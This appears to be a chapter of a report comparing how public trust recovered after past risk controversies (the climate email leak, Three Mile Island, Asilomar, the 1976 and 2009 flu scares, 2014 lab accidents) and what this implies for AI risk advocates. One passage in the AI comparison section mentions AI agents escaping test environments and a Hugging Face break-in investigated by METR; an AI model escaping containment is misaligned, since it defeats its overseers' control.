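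Anderegg and Goldsmith also found that searches for "global warming hoax" jumped when the stories about the emails and the glaciers broke, but were lower over the following year than in the year before the leak. Anderegg concluded that scientists were wrong to believe the events had permanently damaged public trust.

Search records alone cannot support that conclusion. Hope (2014) points out in *What Google searches can (and can't) reveal about climate skepticism* that someone who types "global warming hoax" may be looking for evidence of fraud or for a rebuttal, and Goldsmith himself warned against guessing at people's motives. People can also stop searching because they have made up their minds.

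The scandal lasted much longer among people who already opposed climate science, and sceptical bloggers kept quoting the emails. DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014) reported that a later study in the same journal contrasted the public's brief interest with these bloggers' "continued and growing fascination".

### Why the recession and party leaders may explain more

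The leak came during the worst recession in decades. Unemployment had risen from 6.6 percent in October 2008 to about 10 percent, and people who fear losing their jobs tend to worry less about distant dangers. Gallup's annual polls allow a simple test of this explanation because they also cover environmental problems unrelated to the emails. The table gives the percentage of Americans who worried "a great deal" about each problem, from Gallup (2025).

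| Problem | March 2009 | March 2010 | March 2016 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution of drinking water | 59 | 50 | 61 | 54 |
| Pollution of rivers and lakes | 52 | 46 | 56 | 51 |
| Air pollution | 45 | 38 | 43 | 40 |
| Loss of tropical rain forests | 42 | 33 | 39 | 40 |
| Extinction of species | 37 | 31 | 42 | 40 |
| Global warming | 34 | 28 | 37 | 40 |

Worry about global warming fell by six points between the polls before and after the leak. Worry about the other five environmental problems, including drinking water, fell by six to nine points, although the leaked emails weren't about them. A general loss of interest in the environment is therefore enough to explain the fall in worry about global warming.

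The emails may still have made people doubt news about global warming. The share who thought the news exaggerated its seriousness rose from 41 to 48 percent in the same year, but it had already risen six points in the year before the leak. Gallup has no equivalent question about rivers for comparison.

In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of public concern over a longer period, from 2002 to 2010. They then tested which of five factors moved with it: extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, elite cues and campaigning by advocates on both sides. Elite cues and the economy had the largest effects, while scientific information had little effect and weather had none. The Journalist's Resource's *Shifting public opinion on climate change* quotes their finding that concern rose with statements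 by Democrats in Congress and fell with Republican votes against environmental measures.

The dates fit this account. Concern began to fall in late 2007, two years before the leak, after Republicans had started to question the seriousness of climate change. Brulle and Jenkins (2012) explain in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* that it fell again when Republicans campaigned against the Senate's climate bill in the second half of 2009.

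The conclusion sounds more certain than the statistics justify. The data cover nine years, or only 36 quarters, which is not many for separating the effects of five kinds of cause. When the researchers added the previous quarter's level of concern to their model, none of the factors remained significant. They gave technical reasons for leaving that variable out, but other statisticians might disagree. Politicians also respond to voters, so some Democrats may have spoken up because concern was already rising.

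The leak and the politics were connected, because Inhofe and his allies used the emails to support a campaign they had already begun. Without the leak they would probably have found other material, but the emails gave them a better story than a dispute about computer models would have.

### The recovery, year by year

Gallup has asked the same questions nearly every March. The table combines its 2025 figures with those from its March 2026 poll, reported in *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

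| March of | Worry a great deal about global warming (%) | Think the news exaggerates it (%) | Think human activity is the main cause (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 41 | 33 | 61 |
| 2008 | 37 | 35 | 58 |
| 2009 | 34 | 41 | not asked |
| 2010 | 28 | 48 | 50 |
| 2011 | 25 | 43 | 52 |
| 2012 | 30 | 42 | 53 |
| 2013 | 33 | 41 | 57 |
| 2014 | 34 | 42 | 57 |
| 2015 | 32 | 42 | 55 |
| 2016 | 37 | 34 | 65 |
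| 2017 | 45 | 34 | 68 |
| 2018 | 43 | 33 | 64 |
| 2019 | 44 | 35 | 66 |
| 2020 | 46 | 37 | 64 |
| 2021 | 43 | 38 | 64 |
| 2022 | 43 | 38 | 65 |
| 2023 | 39 | 39 | 62 |
| 2024 | 42 | 37 | 61 |
| 2025 | 40 | 41 | 62 |
| 2026 | 44 | 32 | 64 |

Each reading has a margin of error of about four points, so most year-to-year changes mean little. Worry kept falling until 2011, returned to its March 2009 level in 2014, and passed its 2007 peak in 2017. The share of people who believed the news exaggerates the problem stayed above 40 percent for seven years, then dropped suddenly in 2016.

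Belief in warming itself recovered sooner. Yale and George Mason University's *Americans' Global Warming Beliefs & Attitudes* (2011) found that 57 percent of Americans believed the world was warming in January 2010, 61 percent that June and 64 percent in May 2011. About two and a half years after the low point, the figure was 70 percent, nearly the same as in 2008, according to Climate Access. It has not moved far since. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2025) put it at 69 percent in May 2025. NCSE, a group that defends science teaching, reported 72 percent for that autumn in a summary also titled *Climate Change in the American Mind*.

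*Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a survey by Yale and George Mason University, gives the latest reading, 68 percent in April 2026. It also found that 66 percent were at least somewhat worried about global warming, slightly more than before the leak, and that 54 percent knew most scientists believe warming is happening, up from the 34 percent that Discover reported for January 2010.

The evidence that trust in the scientists recovered is much weaker. In May 2011, 76 percent of Americans trusted scientists on global warming. That was still about seven points below 2008 and two points above the level just after the leak, a gain well within sampling error. The long-running surveys track belief in global warming and worry about it, and both could have recovered even if people thought no better of the scientists.

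The Senate never voted on its climate bill, the Copenhagen summit produced no binding treaty, and Congress passed no major climate law until 2022. The leak was probably a minor cause. The bill had stalled behind Obama's health care reform, and the Copenhagen talks were in trouble before the leak. Still, a few bad months can do advocates great harm if they come when a law could pass, even if the public soon forgets them.

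### Republicans did not come back

The national averages combine a rise in worry about global warming among Democrats and independents with a fall among Republicans. From 2009 to 2016, an average of 49 percent of Democrats, 29 percent of independents and 15 percent of Republicans told Gallup that they worried a great deal. Since 2017 the averages have been 69 percent for Democrats, 45 percent for independents and 11 percent for Republicans. In March 2026 the Republican figure was 6 percent, the lowest on record.

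The gap is as wide on the cause of warming. In 2001, 72 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans blamed human activity, a difference of 20 points. In 2026 the figures were 90 and 28 percent, a difference of 62 points. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions* reports that the share of liberal Democrats who called global warming very important to their vote rose by 12 points between 2014 and the autumn of 2025, to 65 percent. Among conservative Republicans, the share fell by four points over the same period, to 4 percent.

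Conservatives reacted most strongly to the leaked emails, but Republicans and Democrats had been moving apart on environmental issues since long before the leak. *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that party had become steadily more important to people's views on the environment. People divided by party only as they learned about an issue and found out where their party's leaders stood.

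The share of Republicans who worried a great deal or a fair amount about the climate also rose for a time, from 31 percent in 2015 to 40 percent in 2016 (Gallup 2016), so some were still open to persuasion after the scandal. Their worry fell again under President Trump, who had called climate change a hoax. Republicans who worried about the climate may also have left the party, which would account for some of the decline.

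### What brought concern back

Many scientists hoped the inquiries would restore their reputation. The Yale figure for belief rose four points between January and June 2010, as the first reports came out, but with about 1,000 people in each survey, chance could easily produce that rise. Gallup's measure of worry kept falling until March 2011, eight months after Russell reported. Most Americans had never heard of the emails, so an announcement that the emails were harmless could not have reassured them. The inquiries probably mattered more to universities, journalists and officials, who needed to know whether they could keep relying on Jones and Mann.

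Scientists also changed how they worked. In August 2010, a review by an international group of science academies recommended reforms to the IPCC, and in 2011 the IPCC adopted a policy on conflicts of interest and a procedure for correcting errors. The Climatic Research Unit released nearly all its remaining weather station data in July 2011. Hardly any voters can have noticed these changes, but the changes deprived critics of a good argument.

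They also made it easier for an outsider to check the results. Richard Muller, a physicist at Berkeley who had publicly doubted the existing temperature records, built a new one, partly funded by a foundation of Charles Koch, an industrialist who opposed climate regulation. His record matched the old ones, and in 2012 he called himself a converted sceptic. Muller's support was more convincing than another statement from Jones's colleagues, because his reputation and some of his funding would have led people to expect a different result.

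The weather is a plausible cause of some of the recovery. Gallup found that worry rose by at least five points in each of 2012, 2016 and 2017, the three years when a large majority of Americans said the winter had been unusually warm. In 2016 worry rose by nine points among both Republicans and independents, which suggests a cause that affected everyone, such as a warm winter. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, however, found that weather had no effect up to 2010. Three winters are too few to settle the matter, and the 2017 rise may also reflect Donald Trump's election, which came between the 2016 and 2017 polls.

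The end of the recession fits the evidence up to 2016 at least as well. Between 2010 and 2016, worry about all six environmental problems rose by between five and eleven points, and worry about global warming rose by nine. By 2025, worry about water, air and species had fallen back, but worry about warming had risen a little further, mostly among Democrats and independents.

Americans became worried about climate change again mainly because the economy improved and the planet kept warming, which had little to do with whether they had forgiven the scientists.

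### How far the comparison with AI holds

The email leak resembles the crises at OpenAI in some ways. In both cases, private messages came out that opponents could quote against people who had warned of a danger, most of the public paid little attention, and committed critics remembered for years. The climate figures suggest that such a scandal does little lasting harm to public concern, but that once party leaders have taken opposite sides, the gap between the parties can last much longer than the scandal.

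Climate scientists began with a much stronger reputation than AI risk advocates have. About 83 percent of Americans trusted scientists on global warming in 2008. Few Americans have heard of Toner or effective altruism, so a scandal may be the first thing many people learn about them. Climate scientists also did not run the companies whose products they warned about, so nobody could suspect that their warnings were advertising.

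The largest difference between climate and AI warnings is the evidence. Between 90 and 100 percent of climate scientists are convinced that humans are warming the planet, according to six studies that Yale and George Mason University cite. Thermometer records go back more than a century, which is why Russell's team could test the unit's work in two days. No inquiry could test a forecast of extinction from AI in the same way, because there are no past cases to count. Informed people also disagree far more about AI. Sceptics and worried participants debated the risk in 2023 and were still far apart at the end.

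If a leak embarrassed AI risk advocates as badly as the emails embarrassed Jones, an inquiry could establish whether they had been honest, but it could not show that they were right. Their best substitute for a temperature record like his is narrower claims that outsiders can check, such as how often AI agents escape from test environments. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was one such check, and OpenAI's own disclosures supported the basic facts. These checks can show that companies sometimes lose control of their systems, but the claim that this could lead to human extinction still depends on argument. Listeners therefore have to rely more on their opinion of the person making the argument than they did with Jones's temperature record.

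## Nuclear accidents, gene-splicing and flu in earlier disputes over risk

The leaked climate emails embarrassed scientists without changing the evidence for warming. In some other disputes over risk, events seemed to show whether the warnings had been right. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 appeared to vindicate the critics of nuclear power. Molecular biologists warned about their own gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and had mostly withdrawn the warning by 1980. In 1976, American health officials prepared the country for a flu pandemic that never came.

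### Three Mile Island seemed to prove the critics right

Early on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and worried that the reactor had too much water when it had too little. About half of the core melted, although nobody knew this until years later.

Critics such as the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and the Union of Concerned Scientists had long warned that a serious accident was possible, and engineers had given more precise warnings. In 1977 Carlyle Michelson of the Tennessee Valley Authority drafted a report on how operators who relied on the water level in one part of a reactor could misjudge the level in the rest. The same year, a similar accident began at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but an operator closed a backup valve in time. The manufacturer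 and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) knew about the report and the Davis-Besse accident but did not effectively warn other plants.

The damage outside the plant was slight. Federal experts estimated that nobody nearby had received more than 100 millirems of radiation, a fifth of the yearly limit for a member of the public, and projected about one extra cancer death within fifty miles. Chauncey Kepford, a chemist who represented an antinuclear group, told Congress that hundreds or even thousands might die. Most later health studies found no effect, though a team at the University of North Carolina disagreed. Jan Beyea, a prominent critic of nuclear power, helped carry out one of the studies that found no convincing evidence of harm.

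In his history *Three Mile Island*, J. Samuel Walker concludes that supporters of nuclear power had underestimated the risk of a major accident and critics had overstated the likely consequences. Walker was the NRC's own historian, but the evidence supports him on both points. The public judged the accident less carefully. Two children's books published in 2002, for example, covered it in a series on disasters that included the sinking of the *Titanic*.

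### What the accident did to public opinion

Pollsters had asked about nuclear power for years, so several questions have results from before and after the accident. The figures below come from Walker, Gallup, and *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, an article in *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future.

| Question | Before | Just after |
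|---|---|---|
| Approve of building more plants (New York Times–CBS) | 69% (July 1977) | 46% |
| Approve of a plant in their community (New York Times–CBS) | 55% (July 1977) | 38% |
| Want operations cut back until rules are stricter (Gallup) | 40% (1976) | 66% |
| Lead of those who favour more plants over those who oppose them (Harris) | 26 points (October 1978) | 1 point |
| Think plants are very or somewhat safe (Harris) | 64% (October 1978) | 67% |

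The Three Mile Island accident clearly reduced support for building nuclear plants, but comparisons with polls from well before it exaggerate its effect. In the New York Times–CBS poll, the share of Americans who disapproved of a plant in their own community rose from 33 percent in July 1977 to 56 percent in April 1979. Harris had already found 56 percent opposed in October 1978, five months before the accident. The two polls had different sponsors and question wording, so they aren't exactly comparable, but much of the rise had probably happened before the accident. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which the sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap found that the accident reinforced a decline in support that had begun in the mid-1970s.

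Belief that the plants were safe hardly changed. People may have concluded that the emergency systems had worked, or they may have always thought nuclear power was necessary and dangerous. On questions that linked new plants to safety, opposition varied by 40 percentage points depending on how much assurance the wording gave.

In 1978, Resources for the Future asked Americans whether they sympathized with the antinuclear movement, a question that comes close to measuring the standing of the people who had warned about nuclear power. It asked again a year later, three months after the Three Mile Island accident. The neutral share had fallen from 44 percent to 35 percent, but the sympathetic share had risen by only four points, and the unsympathetic share had risen by about the same amount. The accident was the most famous in American nuclear history and of a kind the movement had predicted,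 yet it made Americans more divided about the movement without making it much more popular.

The critics gained more among people already interested in the subject. At least 65,000 people attended a rally in Washington on 6 May, the largest American protest against nuclear power up to then. President Jimmy Carter's advisers worried that a rival could use antinuclear feeling against him in the 1980 election.

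Pennsylvania's governor, Richard Thornburgh, also relied on the critics' credibility. In early 1980 the plant's owner wanted to release radioactive krypton gas from the damaged building. At one public meeting, furious residents called NRC officials liars and murderers. Thornburgh asked the Union of Concerned Scientists for advice, and its experts reported that releasing the gas would pose no serious radiation hazard. Residents then tolerated the release fairly calmly. Other factors helped, including Thornburgh's own support for the plan, but reassurance from well-known opponents of nuclear power was hard to dismiss as self-serving.

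### The Kemeny Commission and the partial rebound

Carter appointed a twelve-person commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, and left out anyone associated with strong views for or against nuclear power. Six months later, the commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* called for "fundamental changes" in the NRC and probably in the industry. The commission took no position on whether the country should keep nuclear power. Its *Attitudes and Practices* blamed a "mindset" and said the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not failed.

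A proposal to stop issuing construction permits fell just short of a majority on the commission, and Nader said the report had "no teeth". Much of what the report recommended still took effect. Carter replaced the NRC's chairman, the NRC suspended new licences while it worked on reforms, and utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. These changes came within about a year, far faster than anything Congress did about AI after the crises of 2026. The government already had a nuclear regulator with legal powers, but Congress would have had to create one for AI.

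The investigations also damaged trust in officials. In April 1979, 69 percent of residents near the plant approved of how the government had managed the emergency, but by March 1980 only 32 percent did. In between, the public read critical reports and transcripts of the NRC's private meetings, in which the chairman compared himself and the governor to "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions". As with the climate emails, candid private remarks looked much worse in print than they had sounded at the time. *Three Mile Island* attributes the fall in approval partly to these disclosures and partly to continuing fear of radiation.

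Nationally, support for nuclear power recovered and then wavered. In the Harris polls, people who favoured more plants led opponents by 1 point in the spring of 1979 and by 19 in August. Their lead disappeared twice in October and November, around the time of the Kemeny report, and was 12 points in January 1980, nine months after the accident. By then, support had regained 11 of the 25 points it had lost. Similarly, the share who told Gallup they favoured cutting back operations fell from 66 to 55 percent by 1980, reversing 11 points of a 26-point rise. Connie de Boer and Ineke Catsburg, who collected polls on nuclear accidents for *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1988, also described a jump in opposition followed by a partial recovery.

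Accounts differ on what happened next. Rosa, in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, wrote that Americans stayed ambivalent until the much worse accident at Chernobyl in April 1986 turned most of them firmly against new plants. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports that his analysis found that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, alongside the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. On either account, the rebound of 1979 was incomplete. Langer Research (2011) put support for more plants at 61 percent in the mid-1970s and 19 percent in May 1986.

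Support returned slowly. On Gallup's newer question about using nuclear energy for electricity, 62 percent of Americans were in favour in 2010, 44 percent in 2016, and 49 percent in Gallup (2019). The *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2025) reported 72 percent in favour. People can favour existing plants without wanting new ones, so these figures do not show exactly when support returned to its pre-accident level.

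*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the accident as evidence that a single alarming event can greatly change public opinion. Polls partly support this, but the accident alone did not decide the industry's future. *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?*, by Nathan Hultman and Jonathan Koomey, notes that 40 percent of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, when utilities already faced high costs and slowing demand for electricity.

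The accident's effects also varied by country. According to Bauer and colleagues, it strengthened the case against nuclear power in the United States, while favourable opinion surged in France. They argue that people interpret a distant accident through the views of the technology already held in their country. If so, an AI incident could raise concern in one country and have no effect in another.

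### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

The dispute over recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, began in June 1971, when the microbiologist Robert Pollack phoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. Berg's group was planning to combine genes from bacteria with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Pollack objected to putting such genes into a microbe that could live in the human gut. The fear was reasonable, because SV40 had already contaminated some batches of polio vaccine without anyone noticing. Berg postponed the experiment.

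New methods soon made it possible to join DNA from any two organisms. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that in July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to pause three types of experiment, and that they all complied. By issuing this warning, the committee's members gave up a head start in one of the most exciting fields in biology.

About 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume the gene-splicing experiments that had been paused. They agreed to go ahead, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the call for a pause but voted against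 the organizers' proposals. The organizers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, made the recommendations conditions of its grants. The biologists probably expected this to settle the matter, but it did not, because their warning had alerted people outside their field.

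### The Cambridge hearings and the bills that died

Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for some of the riskier gene-splicing experiments. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings on the plan in the summer of 1976, and the city council halted the work while a board of residents studied it. According to Cambridge Day, the board's seven members met twice a week for four months. They included a physician, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, and none of the seven had done biological research.

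After listening to experts who disagreed for four months, the board agreed unanimously that the research should continue under rules adapted from the NIH's. The council made the rules law in 1977, with Vellucci's support. The residents on the board knew nothing about the field at first, but they reached a conclusion that most biologists could accept. No comparable group of residents has decided what an AI company may test.

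In 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts and Representative Paul Rogers of Florida led competing efforts to pass laws regulating all gene-splicing research, including research at private companies, which the NIH's rules did not cover. Biologists lobbied hard against the bills, and Congress passed none of them.

By then, the biologists had evidence that the danger was smaller than they had feared. Specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. In 1979 NIH researchers reported that when they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, the DNA was far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules several times from the end of 1978, and by 2015 those rules placed few limits on the work.

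### Whether Asilomar built trust or taught scientists to keep quiet

Many scientists remember Asilomar as a triumph. On this view, the public came to trust biologists because they stopped when they saw a danger and set their own rules, and the field later produced drugs such as synthetic insulin. *Taking responsibility* (2025), an article in *Science*, questions that story. It calls the meeting "near-mythic" and traces its influence more to the idea that scientists should regulate themselves than to any specific rule.

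Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981 and had to write and defend its rules, remembered the meeting's aftermath less fondly. He described "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety" and thought that the scientists had put their own freedom at risk by restricting themselves. Watson came to regret signing the call for a pause. A young biologist who watched this happen could easily have concluded that raising an alarm brings hearings, lawsuits and bills in Congress, even when the danger proves small.

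Nobody seems to have surveyed Americans' trust in molecular biologists both before 1974 and after 1980, so neither side can cite a measured change. The later behaviour of scientists is better evidence. In January 2012, leading influenza researchers agreed to a 60-day pause in experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals, and the pause lasted a year. Biologists were evidently still willing to warn about their own field, although these researchers were under more pressure than Berg had been because critics had already attacked their experiments.

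Grace, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared Asilomar with efforts to prepare for AI risk. She found that both involved speculative arguments outside most participants' expertise, but that respected biologists had led the effort in their field, whereas AI researchers rarely did so in 2015. That has since changed, as Hinton, Bengio and many company employees have spoken out. The two cases still differ in that Berg's colleagues could test their worst fears on mice within five years.

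Berg and his colleagues do not seem to have suffered lasting damage to their reputations for a warning that proved exaggerated. Berg won a Nobel Prize in 1980. They had described the danger as uncertain, asked for a temporary halt instead of a ban, and relaxed the rules when the evidence improved. People who predict disaster by a particular date will find it harder to revise their position without looking foolish.

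### The pandemic that did not come in 1976

In early February 1976 a young soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, a US Army base in New Jersey. Tests showed he had a type of virus found in pigs, which experts thought was related to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918. About a dozen other soldiers at the base fell ill, and blood tests suggested that some 200 more had caught the virus without becoming seriously sick.

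David Sencer, director of the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole country. President Gerald Ford announced the plan on 24 March, with the famous polio researchers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin beside him. Manufacturers' insurers refused to cover side effects, so Congress passed a law in August that made the government liable instead. Vaccination began on 1 October.

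The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. More than 40 million Americans had received the vaccine by 16 December, when officials suspended the programme because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a condition that can cause paralysis. Later studies found about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, dismissed Sencer early in 1977.

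Califano then asked two Harvard professors, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they found no dishonesty. They criticised experts for being too confident in theories built on little evidence, and officials for making several decisions at once when they could have separated them. One adviser had asked whether the government could make the vaccine but store it until the virus reappeared. That would have caused little delay if a pandemic had begun, and would have prevented nearly all of the paralysis.

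Sencer defended his decision thirty years later, arguing that it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake. He had a point, because a decision can be reasonable even if the danger never arrives. But he had not told the public clearly how uncertain he was, and his reasoning did not require vaccinating people before anyone outside the base fell ill.

The affair ended Sencer's career at the CDC, but the agency was well regarded decades later. In July 2009 Gallup found that 61 percent of Americans rated its work good or excellent, the highest rating of any federal agency in the poll. There is no comparable rating from before 1976, so it is unknown how far the agency's standing had fallen earlier, if it fell at all.

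### The accusations after the 2009 pandemic

Another swine influenza virus appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009, and this one spread around the world. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June. Most cases were mild, and governments were left with large stocks of unused vaccine. France had ordered 94 million doses but vaccinated fewer than one person in ten.

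In June 2010 a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused the WHO of causing an unjustified scare. The same month, journalists reported in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, that some experts who had advised the WHO on pandemics had also taken money from drug companies. The WHO had kept the membership of its emergency committee secret, so outsiders could not check who else had such ties.

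Fineberg, who had investigated the swine flu affair of 1976, led the WHO's independent review. His committee reported in 2011 finding no evidence of misconduct or of commercial influence on decisions. It criticised the WHO for its secrecy about advisers and for a definition of "pandemic" that left out the severity of the disease. Inquiries had reached a similar verdict on the climate scientists a year earlier.

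The charge of false alarm was partly wrong. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but a study published in 2012 estimated that the virus had killed roughly 280,000 people in its first year, most of them under 65. That toll was within the range of an ordinary flu year, though the victims were much younger than usual.

Surveys suggest that the effect on trust varied greatly by country. In Gallup's polls, the CDC's rating was 60 percent in 2013, almost the same as in 2009. In France, doubts spread from the disputed flu vaccine to vaccines for other diseases. Repeated health surveys there found that the share of adults with an unfavourable view of vaccination in general rose from about 10 percent in 2005 to 38 percent in 2010. By 2016 about three-quarters held a favourable view, compared with nine in ten before the pandemic.

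The French figures are the best evidence in these cases that an alarm seen as false can damage trust for years. But they measure opinions of vaccines, and someone can reject a vaccine while still believing officials who say a virus is dangerous.

### The laboratory accidents of 2014

In 2014 US government laboratories had a series of embarrassing accidents, though nobody became ill. In June, CDC staff may have been exposed to live anthrax because a laboratory had failed to kill the bacteria before sending them to colleagues. In July, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storeroom on the NIH campus. The CDC then revealed that one of its laboratories had accidentally shipped a dangerous bird flu virus.

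Scientists who opposed experiments that make viruses more dangerous had warned that even excellent laboratories make mistakes. On 17 October the White House stopped new funding for such work on influenza and two other viruses. None of the accidents had involved that kind of experiment, so they gave the critics a chance to press their case but did not prove it. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 under a new review procedure. President Trump ordered another pause in May 2025, after the Covid-19 pandemic revived the dispute.

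The CDC's rating fell to 50 percent in November 2014, but the first American cases of Ebola that autumn probably hurt its reputation more than the accidents did. Few people outside biology probably followed the funding pause, which suggests that warnings can change policy through a few officials while the public barely notices.

### How the cases compare, and why they are not a fair sample

In the table, recovery means something different in each case, because no survey followed trust in the people who warned throughout.

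| Case | Kind of crisis | Outcome | Years to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | System incident | New safety rules; fewer Americans wanted more plants | Less than half of lost support regained in 1 year; no full recovery before Chernobyl, 7 years later |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1980 | Insiders' warning, later scaled back | Research rules but no federal law | About 5 until the dispute faded |
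| Swine flu, 1976 | Failed intervention by officials | Vaccination stopped; CDC director dismissed | Unknown; CDC highly rated by 2009 |
| Influenza pandemic, 2009 | Official warning that many thought exaggerated | Reviewers found secrecy but no misconduct | None visible in US ratings of the CDC; more than 6 for French views of vaccines |
| Laboratory accidents, 2014 | System incident | Pause in some research funding | 3 until funding resumed |

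Five cases would be too few to support a general rule even if they had been picked at random. These five are also famous, which distorts the comparison because people remember a warning if a disaster followed, if the response was costly, or if somebody later found the story useful. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (2025) describes how Asilomar's admirers returned there in February 2025 for its fiftieth anniversary. Hardly anyone outside biology remembers that an earlier conference at the same place dealt with the risks of tumour viruses.

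This effect can be strong. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings and 10 come true. If people remember all 10 but only 9 of the 90 that came to nothing, more than half of the warnings they remember will have been right. Someone who studied only the remembered cases would think warnings about five times as reliable as they are.

In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow warned that within the next decade, without great luck, at least one severe nuclear accident would breach a plant's containment, the structure meant to hold radiation in. Walker points out that this did not happen. Chernobyl was far worse than Three Mile Island, but its reactor had no containment building of the Western type. The failed forecast did little harm to Perrow's reputation, and his book is still a standard work on accidents.

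The distortion can also discredit people who give warnings. If a government acts on a warning and prevents the disaster, the public sees only the expense and may remember the warning as a false alarm. The work to fix computers before the year 2000 is a common example, and experts still disagree about how much of it was necessary.

People also forget near misses. The 1977 valve failure at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, was much like the start of the Three Mile Island accident, but a study of nuclear scares would leave it out because no scare followed. If the operator had reacted more slowly, the famous accident might have happened there two years earlier, when public support for nuclear power was higher.

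A study would be fairer if researchers chose the cases before knowing how they ended. They could, for example, take every warning of a technological danger on the front pages of a few newspapers in 1975 and trace what happened over the next twenty years to the danger and to the reputation of whoever gave the warning. The sample would still leave out warnings that no editor noticed, such as Michelson's report on misleading water levels.
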